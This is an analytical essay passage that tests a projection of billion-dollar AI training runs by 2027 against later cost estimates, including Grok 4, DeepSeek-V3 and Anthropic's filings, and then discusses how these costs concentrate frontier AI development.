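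## The billion-dollar projection and the evidence since

Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced AI model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. They started from GPT-4, the most expensive model in their data, and extended its $40 million cost at the historical growth rate from its release in March 2023:

cost at the start of 2027 = $40 million × 2.4^3.8 ≈ $1.1 billion

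The exponent is the number of years from mid-March 2023 to January 2027. At this growth rate, the cost passes $1 billion in mid-November 2026, so the projected date has only just arrived.

Small changes in the assumptions move that date by months or years. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of the study's 90% interval for the growth rate, and for costs based on cloud prices. In the revised study, those costs grew by a factor of 2.5 a year.

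| Starting point | Growth per year | Cost at the start of 2027 | Passes $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, amortized, $40 million | 2.0 | $0.6 billion | November 2027 |
| GPT-4, amortized, $40 million | 2.4 | $1.1 billion | November 2026 |
| GPT-4, amortized, $40 million | 2.9 | $2.3 billion | March 2026 |
| GPT-4, cloud price, $79 million | 2.5 | $2.6 billion | December 2025 |
| Gemini Ultra, cloud price, $192 million | 2.5 | $3.2 billion | September 2025 |

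An error in the starting cost matters just as much. The study's error range for GPT-4 runs from $12 million to $160 million. If costs grow by a factor of 2.4 a year, they pass $1 billion in April 2025 starting from the top of that range, and in April 2028 starting from the bottom. Fattorini and her co-authors thought an early date more likely than a late one, because cloud prices and press reports both suggested higher costs than they had estimated.

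The calculation also starts from GPT-4's cost, which was a record, rather than from the fitted trend line. The line describes typical costs among the ten largest models, and individual models scatter widely around it (it accounts for 58% of the variation in the logarithm of cost). GPT-4 is almost certainly well above the line. Projecting from its cost therefore assumes that some later model will be as far above the trend as GPT-4 was, which is plausible but separate from the assumption about the growth rate.

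The study's abstract refers to the trend in development costs, but the $40 million used in the calculation covers only the final training run. The authors put the full development cost of the leading models at over $100 million. At the same growth rate, $100 million becomes $1 billion by about the end of October 2025, a year earlier than the projection from $40 million. The restriction to publicly announced models could instead make the date later, because a $1 billion run would not count if the company never released the model.

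### What the hardware costs to buy

Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, twenty times the amortized cost of the training run. Across their data, acquisition costs are 10 to 100 times amortized costs, depending on how long the run lasted and how old the chips were. The amortized cost is the better guide to the economics of training a model, while the acquisition cost shows how much money a developer has to raise and risk before it can train anything.

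Acquisition costs grew 2.5-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.1 to 3.0. Extending GPT-4's $800 million acquisition cost at that rate gives about $26 billion at the start of 2027.

In Epoch AI's data on AI supercomputers, the most expensive system in June 2022 was Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, at a reported $200 million. By June 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with over $7 billion of hardware. The top cost grew more than threefold a year, but the starting figure looks too low to represent AI developers' spending, since GPT-4's $800 million cluster must have been running by late 2022. Measured from that cluster to Colossus, the top cost grew a little more than twofold a year.

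These purchase prices allow a rough estimate of the hardware a billion-dollar run would need. At the study's depreciation rate, new hardware loses about 9% of its value in 100 days. A 100-day run on all of Colossus would therefore use up about $600 million in hardware value, and a run of the same length with an amortized cost of $1 billion would need about $11 billion of hardware. A single site can hold that much, since Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data center at $38 billion, with servers as the largest lifetime cost.

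### The AI Index's estimates and the decline in disclosure

The AI Index's first estimates with Epoch, in the 2024 edition, put the cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million and Gemini Ultra at $191 million. The 2025 edition raised each estimate by $1 million and added newer models, including Llama 3.1-405B at $170 million and xAI's Grok-2 at $107 million. All of these figures are estimates of the cost of the final training run at cloud prices.

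Neither of those 2024 models cost as much as Gemini Ultra did in 2023, so the series shows no growth at the top. The most expensive models of 2024 are probably missing from it. The 2025 edition cautioned that developers were disclosing less about their training runs, which made costs harder to estimate.

The research chapter of the 2026 edition has no section on training costs, though it estimates the carbon emissions from training Grok 4 at 72,816 tons. Emissions estimates usually start from the energy a run used, which can also be used to make a rough estimate of its cost, so a lack of data can't be the whole reason the section is missing.

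For most of the leading models, though, the data are missing. Stanford HAI reports that parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but this probably understates the real growth because the leading labs have stopped reporting them. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and only 4 with open-source code. In 2020, about as many models were released with open-source training code as without any.

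The newest models labeled on the Index's chart of training times are xAI's Grok 3, the Chinese model GLM-4.6 and the openly developed Olmo 3. None comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The best-known cost estimates since 2024 also leave out those three companies. They are for models from Meta and xAI, which may not have been the most expensive to train at the time.

### Has a run cost a billion dollars?

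The largest detailed estimate for a single model is for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to running 100,000 H100 chips for a little over 100 days. Epoch put the cost at about $490 million, whether calculated as rent at $1.90 to $2.20 per chip-hour or as depreciation of purchased chips plus 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

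In the 2024 study, cloud-price estimates were about twice as high as amortized ones, so the agreement is new. The two methods probably agree here because the rental price is not much higher than the $1.71 an hour that the study's estimate for BLOOM implied for the A100, an older and much slower chip. Both methods use the same number of chip-hours, so their agreement doesn't make that number more reliable. It comes from xAI's often vague public statements about Grok 3 and an assumption about how much more training Grok 4 received. Estimates for the same run can also differ widely. Epoch's estimate of Grok 4's emissions, about 154,000 tons, is more than double the Index's.

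If the $490 million figure for Grok 4 is right, training costs initially rose faster than projected, since the projection implies about $305 million for July 2025. The record training cost grew about 2.9 times a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. That is at the top of the study's interval and close to the rate of 3 times a year that the study found when it excluded TPU-based models.

The record training cost then seems to have stopped rising. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the highest training cost in Epoch's database month by month, counting amortized hardware and energy in 2023 dollars. The projection uses the same kind of cost, so the chart is the most direct test of it. By July 2026 the record was in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. The projection implies almost nineteen times GPT-4's cost, or about $750 million.

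Missing data probably explain much of the shortfall. A year earlier, Grok 4 had already cost more than ten times as much as GPT-4, so the database apparently gained no more expensive model in that year, even though Epoch found that the training compute of frontier language models was still growing about fivefold annually. Poleg also notes that only some models have cost estimates and that the record may change as Epoch adds more. If costs had kept growing by a factor of 2.4 a year after Grok 4, a training run would have passed $1 billion around May 2026. So a billion-dollar run may well have happened, but Epoch's data did not include one as of July.

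Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected such a run much sooner. In an April 2024 interview with Ezra Klein of The New York Times, he said developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year and up to $10 billion within the next two years. Cottier and colleagues took the $1 billion figure to be an amortized cost and noted that it was ahead of the historical trend.

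Later evidence about spending makes a $1 billion final training run in 2024 look unlikely, at least at OpenAI and Anthropic. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $500 million that year on compute for the final runs of several released models, including GPT-4.5. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, according to You, and an estimated $6.8 billion in 2025. If that spending grew at a steady rate, it was about $1.7 billion in 2024, and a $1 billion run would have taken more than half of it, even though the total also covered serving customers. Amodei's figure is more plausible if it included the experiments and other research behind a model.

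By 2026 a billion dollars was about 2.5% of Anthropic's annual compute and infrastructure spending at the third-quarter rate. The company could afford a training run at that price, but that doesn't show that one took place.

Anthropic's November 2026 filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission contains even larger figures, which are easy to mistake for training costs. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem* that the company expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, about $448 billion of it before the end of 2030. Most of this is for infrastructure that will serve users as well as train models.

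The same filing reports a net loss of $23.3 billion for the third quarter, which Rubio-Licht attributes largely to computing costs. But Anthropic had $17 billion in revenue that quarter and spent nearly $10 billion on compute, so most of the loss seems to have come from something else.

### DeepSeek's $6 million model

The main objection to the projection is that training costs don't have to keep rising if a developer can come close to the leaders cheaply. The objection is based on DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. The model competed with much more expensive ones, and DeepSeek reported a training cost of about $6 million.

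The usual reply is that the $6 million leaves out staff, hardware purchases, and the research before the final run. DeepSeek multiplied about 2.8 million GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, so the figure covers only the final run, at cloud prices. DeepSeek would have spent roughly $25 million to $50 million on R&D compute, not counting staff, if the ratios that Denain and Wu found for MiniMax and Z.ai also applied to it.

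But the estimates for American models leave out the same things, which weakens this reply. Llama 3.1-405B's $170 million is also the cost of the final run at cloud prices, and it is almost 30 times DeepSeek's figure. In the 2026 AI Index, Stanford HAI estimates emissions of 597 tons for DeepSeek-V3 and 8,930 tons for Llama 3.1-405B. Emissions depend on the source of electricity as well as the amount, but a fifteenfold difference suggests that DeepSeek's run really was small.

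The stronger reply is that catching up with the leading models costs less than building them. Denain and Wu describe several ways a follower can save on experiments. It can learn from publications and rumors, and sometimes it helps just to know that something is possible. It can also study how a leading model behaves or train on that model's output, a technique known as distillation. Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models for this purpose.

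The spending data only partly support this explanation. A company that can skip experiments should spend a larger share of its R&D compute on final runs. MiniMax's share was more than twice OpenAI's, but Z.ai's was only slightly higher than OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a firm conclusion.

DeepSeek-V3 is therefore evidence against the idea that every competitive developer will need a billion dollars for a training run. But the projection is about the most expensive run, and DeepSeek-V3 is little evidence about that. Seven months after DeepSeek-V3 came out, xAI released Grok 4, whose estimated rental cost was about 80 times as high.

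### Who can stay at the frontier

Fattorini and her co-authors conclude from the rising costs that only a handful of large companies and government institutions can afford to train frontier models. The purchase price of the hardware matters more here than the amortized cost of a run, because someone has to pay for the whole cluster before the first run begins. Developers can rent instead, but renting at this scale also requires large commitments. Anthropic warns in its filing that much of its revenue is not under long-term contract and that it needs significant revenue growth to meet its obligations.

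In 2024, Cottier and colleagues identified investment as a key potential bottleneck, because developers would struggle to raise enough money unless investors expected a return. Investors have continued to provide money so far. Writing for Epoch AI in August 2026, Campbell Hutcheson concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute.

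But the sums are large even for the richest companies. In June 2026, Isabel Juniewicz found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Companies with less revenue will find it harder to keep up. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI.

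Releases of notable models are less concentrated than spending. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba together released 42 of the 95 notable models of 2025, or 44%, and the rest came from many other developers. But a notable model can be much smaller than the largest ones, so this doesn't contradict the paper's conclusion about the frontier.

Cottier and colleagues say that having only a few developers at the frontier could make it easier for them to coordinate on developing AI responsibly. But they warn that the public would have little oversight of a very powerful technology. Fewer perspectives would shape it, and academia and wider society in particular would have less say.

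The study offers no evidence that a small group would coordinate. DeepSeek-V3 also complicates the idea. If other developers can come close to the leading models for a small fraction of the cost, an agreement among the few companies that can afford the largest training runs would leave out developers with capable models.

The concern about oversight has more support. Stanford HAI warns that when training code isn't released, outside researchers are less able to reproduce results, audit how a model was developed and check claims about its safety. High costs make this secrecy harder to get around, though they don't force companies into it, because few outsiders can afford to train a comparable model and study that instead.
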